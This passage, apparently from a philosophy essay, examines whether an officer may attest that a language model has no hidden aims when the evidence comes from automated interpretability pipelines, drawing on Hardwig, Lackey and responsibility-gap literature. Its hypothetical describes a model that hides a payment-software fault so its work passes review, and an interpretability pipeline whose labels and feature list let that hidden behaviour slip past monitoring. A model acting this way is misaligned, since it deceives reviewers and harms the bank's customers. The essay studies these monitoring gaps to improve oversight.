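People make this mistake too. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the new explanation method, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", while the technical paper advises readers to look for recurring themes and distrust individual claims. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the announcement also mentions errors, but they worry that a regulator who remembers the subtitle will treat a description as testimony, and the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence.

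### What could a reader of the summary notice?

Overgeneralisation is the error an attentive officer is most likely to catch, provided the summary keeps some of the detail. The officer can see that a claim about all of a model's aims is too broad if the summary also says that the evidence covers 2,000 features and one set of tests. If the summary leaves out those numbers, the officer can't see the mismatch. The officer might also notice that a claim about what the model "believes" rests on a single method, or that the summary gives no detection rate for a search that found nothing.

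False descriptions are harder to detect. The officer could catch an invented name or chronicle by opening the transcript, but not from the summary alone, because invented details are usually related to the subject. The officer might miss a false claim about the model's reasoning even after checking the transcript. Memorised answers left almost no trace in the agent's own working notes, so there is no reason to expect one in a summary of those notes. When an investigator overlooks a hidden behaviour, the resulting clean report looks exactly like one on a harmless model.

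Shuffled evidence is unusual because a reader can spot it without expertise in interpretability, by opening the cited record and seeing that it belongs to a different passage. But nothing in the summary would prompt a reader to check, since its conclusion may be right and its citations look normal. The auditor's own warnings help little, because only 3 of 39 flawed reports contained one. Yoo did not test whether human readers would be fooled, so it is unknown how many officers would open the record.

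## Can a person vouch for findings nobody has checked by hand?

An officer who signs without opening a single record is relying on work they haven't checked, as people often do. Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He argued that such beliefs can be rational, and that scientists hold many of theirs in the same way.

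### Knowing through other people

Hardwig argued that if A has evidence for a claim, and B has good reason to think that A has done the necessary work, then B has good reason to believe the claim without having evidence of their own. This holds even if B could never do the work, can't judge whether A did it well, and doesn't fully understand the result. Otherwise people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each could check a smaller share of what was known.

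B's reason is odd, though, because it supports the view that A knows what he is talking about, but hearing about A's evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself. Some philosophers disagree, because they count testimony from a good source as evidence like any other. Hardwig thought most of his argument would still hold if they granted that B's reasons depend on A's. A chain of people who rely on each other therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence. B can ask a second expert, C, whether A is any good, but then B is relying on C as well.

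Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then went through millions of photographs, measured 300,000 events and isolated the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. None of them could have revised the theory the experiment bore on, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

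Hardwig concluded that if such a team knows its result, then either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the claim, or the knower is the team, whose members can say "we know" but not "I know". He left the choice to the reader. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he later argued that trust between colleagues is as basic to such knowledge as evidence is.

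This seems to help the officer in the hypothetical case, who relies on the safety team, which relies on the interpretability researchers. But the researchers rely on the agent's report, and the agent relied on labels that another language model had written. No person looked at the activations behind most of those labels, so it is unclear who holds the evidence at the end of the chain.

One answer treats the pipeline as an instrument, like the computers Hardwig's physicists used for their measurements. The people who tested the pipeline then hold the evidence, but only about how well it works in general. They may know that its labels are usually right while knowing nothing in particular about the 2,000 features on the agent's list. The other answer puts the agent itself in A's position, because it ran the experiments and produced the conclusion. Anyone who accepts that still needs a reason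 to trust the agent, and that reason will also come from tests of its general performance, so under either answer the officer's claim depends on how well someone has tested the software.

### Is it enough to pass a finding on?

Even if the officer knows a finding is true, it might still be wrong to assert it. Lackey (2011), in *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge*, argued that a person who knows something is not always in a proper position to state it. One of her cases concerns Matilda, an experienced cancer specialist. Test results for a patient, Derek, arrive on Matilda's day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer, which is true.

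Lackey accepts that Matilda knows the diagnosis, but thinks she should not have stated it flatly. Derek's specialist ought to be able to explain or justify the diagnosis at least in part, and Matilda can't. Her knowledge is second-hand, because it comes only from Nancy, and isolated, because she knows almost nothing else that bears on the question. In another of Lackey's cases, a NASA manager called Smith tells a congressional committee that a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He has neglected his job and learned the cause from a colleague that morning.

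The officer's position is much like Smith's. If a regulator asked why those 2,000 features were the right ones to watch, the officer could only answer that the agent had selected them.

Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reject Lackey's rule, mainly because science could not work under it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, briefed the public on deaths, variants and vaccines. Other people had done most of the analysis, and nobody criticised him for that. Bird and Hills also describe a haematologist whose laboratory sends her only the result when a blood test is straightforward, and the underlying data when it is not. She could check the straightforward tests herself, but she would waste time reaching the same result.

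They add that, oddly, the rule lets Matilda say that Nancy knows Derek has cancer, and that whatever Nancy knows is true, since neither statement draws on expertise in cancer. Yet she may not state that Derek has cancer, even though this follows from the other two statements.

They think Smith did wrong by disappointing the committee's expectation, since it had invited him to apply his expertise to that question. They compare him with Jones, an engineering expert who advises against using O-rings in a nuclear reactor and mentions Challenger as an example. Her knowledge of the accident is just as second-hand, but nobody could reasonably complain. The committee could also infer from Smith's credentials only that he was reliable when he did the analysis himself, and he might still have been a poor judge of whom to believe.

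This defence helps the officer less than it seems to. An attestation concerns one particular model, which puts its signatory in Smith's position rather than Jones's. The haematologist also relies on the laboratory to recognise difficult samples and pass them on, and interpretability pipelines have not been shown to do this reliably. In Yoo's experiment, the report-writing model rarely flagged evidence that came from the wrong case.

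The officer could reply that the attestation comes from the company and that readers are relying on its whole system. Bird and Hills allow for something like this. They suspect they don't share Lackey's intuition because they are used to a national health service, where patients care less about which doctor reads the scan, while a patient paying an expensive specialist expects the specialist to read it. But health service patients have reason to think the system does a good job, and readers of an attestation would need a similar reason to rely on the company's system.

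Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, denies that Matilda could both know the diagnosis and lack the right to state it. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, agree with Lackey that she lacks something, which they identify as a kind of understanding. They think the problem is the quality of her support for the claim, not just its quantity. The difference matters because better tests of the pipeline might supply knowledge the officer lacks, but a statement by an officer who lacks understanding would still be improper even if the pipeline passed every test.

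### How reliable is the pipeline, and at what?

Durán and Formanek defend "computational reliabilism", which holds, roughly, that people can be justified in believing the output of a computation they can't follow if the process that produced it reliably gives true results. According to Heidari and Mohseni's *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), Ortmann similarly argues that scientists may rely on AI once they have established that it is reliable.

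*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* disputes this for medicine, using the example of an AI system that predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. It grants that such systems are often very reliable and accurate, but argues that a system's opacity can undermine a doctor's knowledge when the stakes are high.

Interpretability pipelines face an earlier problem, which is that researchers have measured their reliability mostly on easier cases. Take some invented numbers. Researchers test a pipeline on 200 features that people already understood, and it labels 190 of them correctly. Its measured accuracy is 95%, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. Now suppose that 60% of the million features in the new model are of the same kind as those in the test. The accuracy over the whole million is

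0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × h

where h is the accuracy on the other 40%. Nobody has measured h, so the total could be anything from 57% to 97%. Testing more of the easy features would reduce the sampling error and leave this range almost as wide as before. Features connected with a hidden aim may well belong to the unmeasured 40%, because researchers have no collection of naturally occurring hidden aims to test the pipeline on.

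Even if the labels were 95% accurate throughout, 50,000 would be wrong. The officer's claim depends on none of those wrong labels hiding a feature that belonged on the list of 2,000, so even a highly accurate process can be a poor basis for a claim about every feature.

In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) describes a mistake called "standing substitution" in AI-generated humanities work, and the same mistake can happen here. Every evaluation has an "evaluation contract", which sets out the materials, the tasks, the criteria, the inferences that the result permits and the conditions under which it fails. Standing substitution happens when people use a genuine pass under such a contract as the main support for a stronger claim, add no new evidence to match, and forget the original limits. For example, it may be true that a pipeline labelled 95% of the known features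 correctly, but concluding from this alone that the pipeline is reliable ignores the limits of the test.

It is also unclear what makes a label correct. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder produces more or fewer features, and finer or coarser ones, depending on researchers' choices. Researchers lack a principled basis for preferring one of these divisions. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single true division, and that one can be good for one purpose and poor for another. If so, researchers have to specify the purpose for which a label's accuracy was measured. A label that is good enough to predict which text activates a feature may be useless for deciding whether the model is deceiving someone.

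A reliabilist can accept all of this. Ortmann requires established reliability, and nobody has established it for the harder features. So even if reliability is enough, the officer is not justified in making the broad statement. The officer may be justified in making a narrower one, limited to features like those tested and to the purpose the test served.

### The case for human understanding

Heidari and Mohseni ask what would be left for human scientists if AI became more accurate, less biased and more efficient than they are. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly without explaining why. They think people should use its answers, but that a world that relied on it could no longer explain why a vaccine works, or carry on if it lost the oracle. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is an understanding that humans can share, pass on to new researchers and use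 for human ends.

They divide understanding into comprehension (people can explain a claim, its methods and its limits), critical assessment (they can challenge it and, if necessary, reject it) and capability retention (they keep the skills to do this without depending on one AI system). From this they derive a two-part test: scientists should delegate a task to AI only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. Judgments about which questions matter and what the findings mean should stay with accountable humans.

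An obvious drawback is delay. If AI could cure a disease years sooner, people would die while waiting for others to understand the cure. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test governs what enters the scientific record as understood, and does not stop anyone from using a treatment that has passed clinical trials. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. In an emergency, researchers could even skip the work of understanding if the stakes were exceptional, the people affected or their representatives had decided on it democratically, the researchers disclosed it, and the results got priority for later study. Heidari and Mohseni admit that resources spent on explaining old results can't go towards finding new ones.

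Another objection, drawn from Hardwig's argument, is that scientists have always trusted work they couldn't check. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a scientist relies on a human expert, the expert understands the work and others can question them and hold them to account. When nobody understands an AI system's output, the community has no such person. They accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they regard understanding as a separate aim.

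Even if AI systems counted as members of the community and their understanding filled the gap, humans would still control things they don't understand. At present, AI systems also can't be sanctioned as human members can, and they stake no reputation on their claims. Whether future systems might acquire that standing remains open.

Heidari and Mohseni also consider an AI that knew human values perfectly and could choose research questions better than funders do. They compare its choices to an election prediction, which could not replace the vote even if it were certain, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The comparison also applies to safety, where someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and correctly predicting that the public would accept a risk does not mean the public has accepted it.

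The last objection Heidari and Mohseni consider is that scientists lose understanding all the time, since few could do by hand what their statistical software does. They respond that in the past the understanding usually moved to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whereas AI can take over the whole research cycle, including the checks that would reveal its errors. They discuss the 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem, which used a computer to check more cases than a person could. Mathematicians came to accept it partly because humans had designed the strategy and could understand the program.

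The classical pipeline is a little like that proof, since people designed its steps and can explain what each one is for. An interpretability agent that chooses its own experiments may follow a strategy that no person has understood. But even the classical pipeline is far less dependable than the proof, because a language model writes its labels, while the proof relied on a program that checks a finite list of cases against a fixed rule.

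If understanding is valuable in itself, that is a reason to fund research, but an officer with a release date could reasonably set it aside when deciding whether to sign. The practical argument for understanding is much more relevant to that decision. Accuracy so far doesn't guarantee accuracy in a new domain, and Heidari and Mohseni insist that confirming accuracy there requires a check that does not rest wholly on the systems under examination. In the hypothetical case, one language model could have written the labels, scored them, picked the list and drafted the report.

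Human understanding can also be wrong, as Haklay and colleagues found when they checked a published description of one component. Requiring people to understand a finding makes it easier for them to notice such errors, but does not guarantee that they will.

Heidari and Mohseni separate "verified" findings, which someone has checked by methods that the community accepts, from "understood" ones, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They want papers to mark AI-found results accordingly, and to state when an argument relies on a result that nobody understands. By this standard, the 190 correct labels from the pipeline with 95% accuracy on easy features are verified, and perhaps understood, but its labels on the harder features are neither.

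Understanding the pipeline is also useful to people who care about reliability. It would help researchers guess where h is low, though it would not reveal the value of h. Someone who knows that the usual score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity on text will suspect labels on features that matter mainly for their effect on later computation, and can test those labels next.

The authors followed their own disclosure rules. Heidari states that the wording of the two-part test came from suggestions by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and that Claude identified four of the main objections. She checked every citation against its source. By their standard, Claude's part in the work matters less than whether the two authors can defend the paper without Claude's help.

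### What a group can understand

None of this requires one person to understand everything. Heidari and Mohseni draw on work by Boyd and others, who argue that a group can understand something no single member fully grasps, because its members understand different parts and depend on one another. Boyd also warned that if no member has to grasp anything, it is meaningless to say that the group understands. Heidari and Mohseni therefore require that human members understand the parts, and that the community as a whole can check and contest the result.

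*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) offers a more practical definition. A group understands something collectively when its members have complementary understanding, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can keep this up as people leave and evidence changes. A database that contains the answer can help such a group but can't replace it.

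In the hypothetical company, an engineer may know why the autoencoder has a million features, a researcher may know what instructions the agent received, and a test designer may know which situations the tests left out. The officer could call on them to answer most questions about the method. But if someone asked why a particular feature is labeled "polite refusal" rather than "deception", they would all have to look up what the explainer wrote. Boyd's worry applies fully to most of the individual findings, though it would apply to fewer if people examined a sample.

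Competent members don't make a group trustworthy either. *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* argues that a research group's trustworthiness doesn't reduce to that of its individual members. Two careful researchers can leave a sample unchecked because each believes the other has checked it.

### Who answers for all the choices together?

In *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla argue that a very large collaboration may have nobody who can answer for the choices of method made across the whole study, even when everyone is honest and careful. People in different places make many of these choices, which often involve values. For instance, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough when an error would be harmful, and two teams may decide it differently without discussing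 it.

A pipeline has many choices of this kind. A real sign of a hidden aim reaches the officer only if the autoencoder captures it, the explainer labels it correctly, the agent puts it on the list, and the threshold and filter let it through. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time (again an invented number) and the failures are independent, the pipeline catches about 41% of real signs. Each team might defend 80% as a sensible balance between missed signs and false alarms, but nobody chose 41%, and perhaps nobody has calculated it. Someone needs to calculate it before anyone attests to the whole search.

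Replacing some of the contributors with programs changes this in several ways, a few of them for the better. Engineers can run a program again on the same input, test it on thousands of cases and keep a complete log, which nobody could have done with Hardwig's physicists.

It is harder to learn the reasons for a choice when a language model made it. A colleague who explains why she chose a threshold is usually reporting a choice she remembers, and others can hold her to the explanation later. A language model can also explain its choice, but the explanation may be new text with little connection to what determined the choice. For example, the agent that Haklay and colleagues tested gave explanations that left out any role for memory.

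*Moral trust & scientific collaboration* argues that scientists rely on their colleagues' moral motives as well as on their fear of being caught. If so, a collaboration that hands a colleague's work to a program loses a reason for trust, unless the program has motives that deserve the same trust. An auditor who used the program to find out whether AI systems have such motives would be assuming the answer. Hardwig also pointed out that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for peers. People can check for this by investigating a colleague's finances and friendships, but with a program they would have to investigate its training, which the officer probably can't do.

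Second opinions are also less useful when they come from copies of one model. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, all three may miss it in 20% of cases, and the officer learns almost nothing more from their agreement than from one review.

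### Knowing, understanding and defending

A person can know a claim, understand it or be able to defend it without being able to do all three. Hardwig raised the possibility that someone could know, on a physicist's authority, that a quark is a fundamental particle without having any idea what a quark is. An engineer might understand exactly how a pipeline works and not know whether its findings about a new model are correct. Defending a claim means giving reasons for it and answering objections. A person can do some of this without understanding the mechanism, by showing how others tested the claim and what the tests did not cover. Rehearsed answers can look like a defence for a while, and Zhu and colleagues warn that people who assess understanding may mistake such answers for real understanding.

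None of these philosophers was writing about attestations of AI safety. Applied to the officer, their views ask for different things.

| View | Must the officer know the claim? | Must the officer understand it? | Who must be able to defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwig | Yes, though perhaps only through others or as part of a group | No | Someone in the chain who has the evidence |
| Lackey | Yes, but knowing is not enough | At least in part | The officer, at least in part |
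| Bird and Hills | Yes | Not as a general rule | The officer, if readers reasonably expect it |
| Computational reliabilism | Yes, on the strength of a reliable process | No | Whoever established that the process is reliable |
| Heidari and Mohseni | Yes | The human community must, if the claim is to count as understood | The community, with a named person answering for the conclusion |
| Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla | Their concern is accountability | Their concern is accountability | Someone who can answer for the choices across the whole study |

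Whoever signs an attestation must answer for it, so it needs a defence even on views that require only knowledge. The main disagreement is over how much of that defence the officer may leave to others. Zhu and colleagues argue that accountability requires understanding suited to the assigned responsibility, along with access to the evidence, the authority to decide and a chance to respond. By that standard, the officer doesn't need to be able to interpret any features, but does need to know that the 95% came from features people already understood, and to have the authority to refuse to sign a sentence that leaves this out.

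## Who is responsible if the judgment proves wrong?

Suppose the officer signs the broad statement anyway, and it turns out to be false. A bank uses the model as a coding assistant. The model conceals a fault in payment software so that its work passes review, and the bank's customers lose money. Engineers go back to the release tests and find a feature that was active whenever the model hid a failure. The explainer had labelled it "polite refusal", so the agent left it off the list of 2,000 and the monitoring script did not cover it.

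The customers will want to know who is to blame. A well-known argument in philosophy leads to the answer that nobody is.

### The argument for a gap

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, knowledge and control. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes them as minimum thresholds. A person must know or believe enough of the relevant facts about what they are doing and have enough influence over it. Someone who serves peanuts without knowing that a guest is allergic lacks knowledge, and someone pushed into a stranger by a crowd lacks control.

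Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines, there can be nobody who meets both conditions. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode. For Matthias, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator.

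No manual can specify how a machine will behave when its behaviour comes from its own experience. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The lift's makers could not have predicted this, and nobody operating it gave a bad command. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible. He called the result a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

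Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. A company that tests and sells a fixed version of a language model can at least keep testing the same model. But Matthias thought that with any neural network, people cannot inspect the stored information or, more importantly in his view, find out what information is missing. The officer's statement that a model has no hidden aims is a claim about what is missing from a network.

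Mechanistic interpretability is meant to provide this knowledge, so it could in principle shrink the gap. In the hypothetical case, however, the company used other trained models to do the interpretation. Their errors are about as hard to foresee as the lift's, so the gap has moved from the model to the tools used to interpret it.

Matthias also considered having a human expert verify the machine's conclusions and take responsibility for them. He rejected this for a system meant to diagnose lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, because a clinic that had one would not need the system. Similarly, companies automate interpretability because nobody can read a million features by hand. Experts can still check a sample, though, and that partial knowledge could make them partly responsible.

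### Four things that can go missing

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which people contribute to a wrong but each has a legitimate excuse. At the AI company, the engineers used a standard autoencoder, the researchers read the agent's report with ordinary care, and the officer relied on competent colleagues. If nobody could reasonably have predicted the bad label, nobody deserves blame for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that this weakens the incentive to prevent harm and makes compensation less likely. They also cite Danaher's warning that people who want someone to blame may settle for a scapegoat.

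Moral accountability is the milder duty to explain one's reasons to others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain to a patient how a diagnostic system reached its result. The officer would be in the same position if a customer asked why the company had believed the model was safe and the officer could only repeat the report. This gap exists from the day the officer signs, even if the model never harms anyone.

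Public accountability requires officials to justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. A company officer isn't normally a public official, but if a government department bought the model because of the attestation, a minister might have to explain the purchase to a parliamentary committee using evidence that the company owns and prefers to keep secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, drawing on a book by Virginia Eubanks, describe a similar problem with welfare systems in some American states, where private contractors could not or would not disclose why their software had failed.

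The last gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. People may not realise that they have this duty, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The engineers might think that checking labels is the safety team's job, while the safety team thinks the scoring script has done it. The officer might recognise the weakness but sign anyway to meet the release date. This gap is the easiest of the four to address because it arises before the officer signs, when the company can still change who does what.

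### Is there really a gap, and would it be bad?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, so he disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt AI and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. Lang and colleagues describe two ways of supporting such a denial. The first appeals to accepted standards. If a diagnostic system is right 97.5% of the time and the profession accepts that rate, perhaps its errors involve no wrongdoing that anyone has to answer for. The second traces the harm to a person who chose to delegate. On this view, a hospital that uses AI to run a lottery for scarce resources is as responsible for the outcome as if its staff had thrown darts at a board.

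Appealing to standards does little to help the officer, because there is no accepted figure for how many hidden aims a search may miss. Tracing works better, because people chose to use the pipeline and rely on its report. But identifying those people doesn't settle whether they did anything wrong. Lang and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system with a better record than his own, and the patient dies. Tracing leads to the radiologist, but it is hard to blame him for deferring to the system. The officer has a weaker excuse, because nobody has shown that the pipeline is good at identifying hidden aims.

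Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but asks what would be bad about them. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, quotes his view that "we need not be too concerned". Königs argues that a gap can plausibly arise only when the harm did not come from carelessness or malice, and that a negligent engineer is blameworthy however autonomous the machine is. If he is right, people escape blame only by being careful, so they still have an incentive to be careful.

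Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, much as a calamity is. This seems too quick, since a definition can't show how serious the problem is or what anyone should give up to avoid it. More practically, he argues that people usually infer negligence from a harmful malfunction, but lose this evidence if they can't connect the malfunction to anything the maker did. This is a difficulty for attestations, because a careless search can produce the same clean report as a careful one. Königs's answer therefore depends on records of how people carried out the search.

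Champagne also says that only autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, produces a responsibility gap. An interpretability agent that a company starts, stops and runs again on the same data is far from autonomous in that sense. By his test, the hypothetical case has no responsibility gap, although many of the people involved still have excuses.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and argues that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. Munch and colleagues likewise suggest that a gap can spare individuals from unfair blame and the burden of deciding. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, reply that leaving responsibility unclear exposes people to unfair blame and prevents others from learning from mistakes. A simpler objection to welcoming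 a gap in the case of attestations is that nobody would answer for the company's statement, so the company would have to stop calling it an attestation.

### Too many people to answer

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener takes almost the opposite view to Matthias, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. He is concerned with answerability rather than blame. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

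Kiener illustrates this with Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Most people would be appalled if the driver told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to hear what happened, what care he took and that he recognises his part in it. The answer can be short if the driver plainly did nothing wrong. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, a driver who tried and failed to avoid harming anyone still has a reason to do the next best thing, which Kiener thinks includes answering for the accident.

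Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgment. This dispute matters less for the officer than for the driver, since an attestation expresses a judgment. The engineers and researchers never claimed that the model was safe, so the dispute matters more for them.

If Kiener is right, everyone who contributed to the bank's loss and had a duty to guard against it owes the customers an answer. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman, who argued that each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people contribute. Someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. A smaller causal contribution might make the duty to answer less pressing, but answerability itself doesn't come in degrees.

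This could leave the customers with a dozen people who each truthfully say they did their own job properly. Kiener himself thinks the real challenge is dealing with this abundance in practice. A signature might help, because the customers would then know whom to ask first.

### Does signing fill the gap?

There is a simple argument that attestations avoid the problem altogether. The officer controls what they sign, even if nobody can control what the model does at the bank. They could have refused, asked for more time or narrowed the wording. They chose to state that the model showed no sign of hidden aims, so they are responsible for that statement whatever the model does afterwards.

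Even Matthias allows, in a footnote, that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is the main one for attestation, because attesting means telling people how dangerous a product is.

The argument shows that the officer is responsible for the statement. It doesn't show that the officer is responsible for the customers' losses, because the officer controlled the signature but not the payment software. That would require showing that the signature contributed to the losses. If the company would have held the model back without the signature, then it clearly contributed. If executives had already decided on the release and wanted a signature for the announcement, the signature didn't affect the release, though the bank may still have bought the model because of it.

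The company might also have had a deputy ready to sign if the officer refused, but on Kiener's account that would not excuse the officer. He describes a car owner whose settings caused a crash that an engineer's backup system would otherwise have caused, and concludes that only the owner is answerable. The officer is like the owner, with the deputy in the engineer's place.

An officer may also have less control over whether to sign than it appears. An officer who expects to be dismissed for refusing still has a choice, but a worse one than the argument assumes, and some of the responsibility then belongs to whoever put the officer in that position.

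A more ambitious claim is that signing lets people take on responsibility they would not otherwise have. Champagne and Tonkens have argued that a person can voluntarily accept blame in advance for what a robot will do, and Kiener argued in an earlier paper that a person can do so afterwards. Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each to accept part of the responsibility for errors by medical AI, although none of them is strictly to blame. They oppose putting all the responsibility on one person.

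Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend doesn't pay, despite having done nothing wrong, because they agreed to those terms. Signing an attestation could be an act of the same kind if the attestation said that the signatory would answer for any harm from a hidden aim, and if the signatory understood this and was free to decline. The guarantor also needs enough money to cover the loss. An officer can offer an explanation and perhaps withdraw the model, but few officers could compensate a bank's customers, so a promise of compensation has to come from the company.

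A person who signs a statement is usually answerable for believing it, but hasn't guaranteed that it is true. Signing also can't make an innocent person guilty, since someone who volunteers to take the blame for another person's mistake still didn't make it.

### When is ignorance an excuse?

The officer's most natural defence is that they did not know the feature was mislabelled. Lang and colleagues add to the knowledge condition that ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it.

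In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who gives a premature baby concentrated oxygen, unaware that it can severely damage the eyes. He would have known if he had read his medical journal. Smith called his failure to read it a "benighting act" because it left him unaware of the risk. The treatment was wrong, but he did not know that and was trying to help.

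It is hard to say exactly what the doctor is to blame for. If he is to blame only for not reading the journal, he is no worse than a colleague who also did not read it but happened never to treat such a baby. If he is also to blame for the blindness, his guilt depends partly on luck. On either view, he cannot excuse himself simply by saying that he did not know.

The officer's benighting act might be approving the report without asking how the agent had chosen its 2,000 features. This would be culpable if the company could have answered the question and a competent person in that job would have asked it. If the officer did ask, and the researchers wrongly replied that the labels were 95% accurate on every kind of feature, the researchers bear most of the fault. If no available method could have exposed the bad label, nobody is to blame for missing it.

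But even that last possibility does not excuse the broad statement. Even if the officer was blamelessly ignorant of the hidden aim, they may have known, or could easily have found out, that nobody had measured the pipeline's accuracy on unfamiliar features. An officer who knew this and signed anyway knowingly claimed more than the evidence supported, which would have been wrong even if the model had turned out to be harmless.

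The officer could have defended a narrower statement much more easily, for example that the pipeline correctly labelled 95% of features people already understood and that its accuracy on others was unknown. The loss at the bank would not have made that statement false. Matthias dismissed statistics as an answer to the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not rule out an error in a particular lift. That is true, but a person can know a statistic, report it honestly and answer for it.

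The checks expected of a diligent officer are still unsettled. Engineers in older fields can point to established good practice and show that they followed it. Ryan and colleagues note that machine learning has many published standards but little consensus on what counts as good practice. An accuser trying to prove neglect and an officer trying to disprove it would therefore have equal difficulty.

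### Many hands and one signature

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands", which is the difficulty of finding out who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision. He was writing about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports that Thompson later illustrated the problem with the 2007 banking crisis and the 2010 Gulf oil spill. He noted that some people unfairly avoid blame while others unfairly receive it. He proposed creating bodies responsible for oversight and giving conflicting responsibilities to different organisations.

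The problem overlaps with one that Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla found in large scientific collaborations, where there may be nobody who can answer for the choices of method as a whole. Thompson's version also covers how blame can be distributed unfairly. When nobody is obviously to blame, it is convenient to blame the person who signed the judgment.

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the system and its makers. Tom Lawton and colleagues describe a similar risk for doctors, who may become "liability sinks" for the errors of AI systems they consult.

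Ryan and colleagues analyse a case that shows who can be blamed when an automated system fails. In 2018, a test car with an automated driving system made by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system kept reclassifying what was ahead, and each time it lost the information about the pedestrian's path, so it could not predict a collision in time. The safety driver was distracted and intervened too late. Accident investigators also criticised the company's risk assessment, its failure to monitor drivers' attention, and weak oversight by the regulator. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled with the victim's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

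The driver was partly at fault, because watching the road was her job and she wasn't doing it. But her employer had put her in a role in which people predictably lose concentration, and had not checked whether she was concentrating. A person can be at fault and still take more of the blame than their share of control justifies.

Unlike the safety driver, a senior officer has days or weeks to decide, can question the people who did the work and may be able to stop the release. An officer who has these powers and doesn't use them can't fairly be called a moral crumple zone. The description fits much better if the company has a junior employee sign instead, with no access to the underlying records, no time to examine them and no power to delay the product. That employee would sign just as deliberately as the senior officer, so signing deliberately isn't enough on its own to make it fair to hold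 someone responsible.

### The hypothetical case, actor by actor

Ryan and colleagues propose that safety engineers draw diagrams of responsibility to spread it more fairly. The diagrams use statements of the form "this actor is responsible in this sense for this occurrence". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and an asterisk marks those of an AI system. The diagrams also include resources, such as reports and databases, that one actor produces and another uses.

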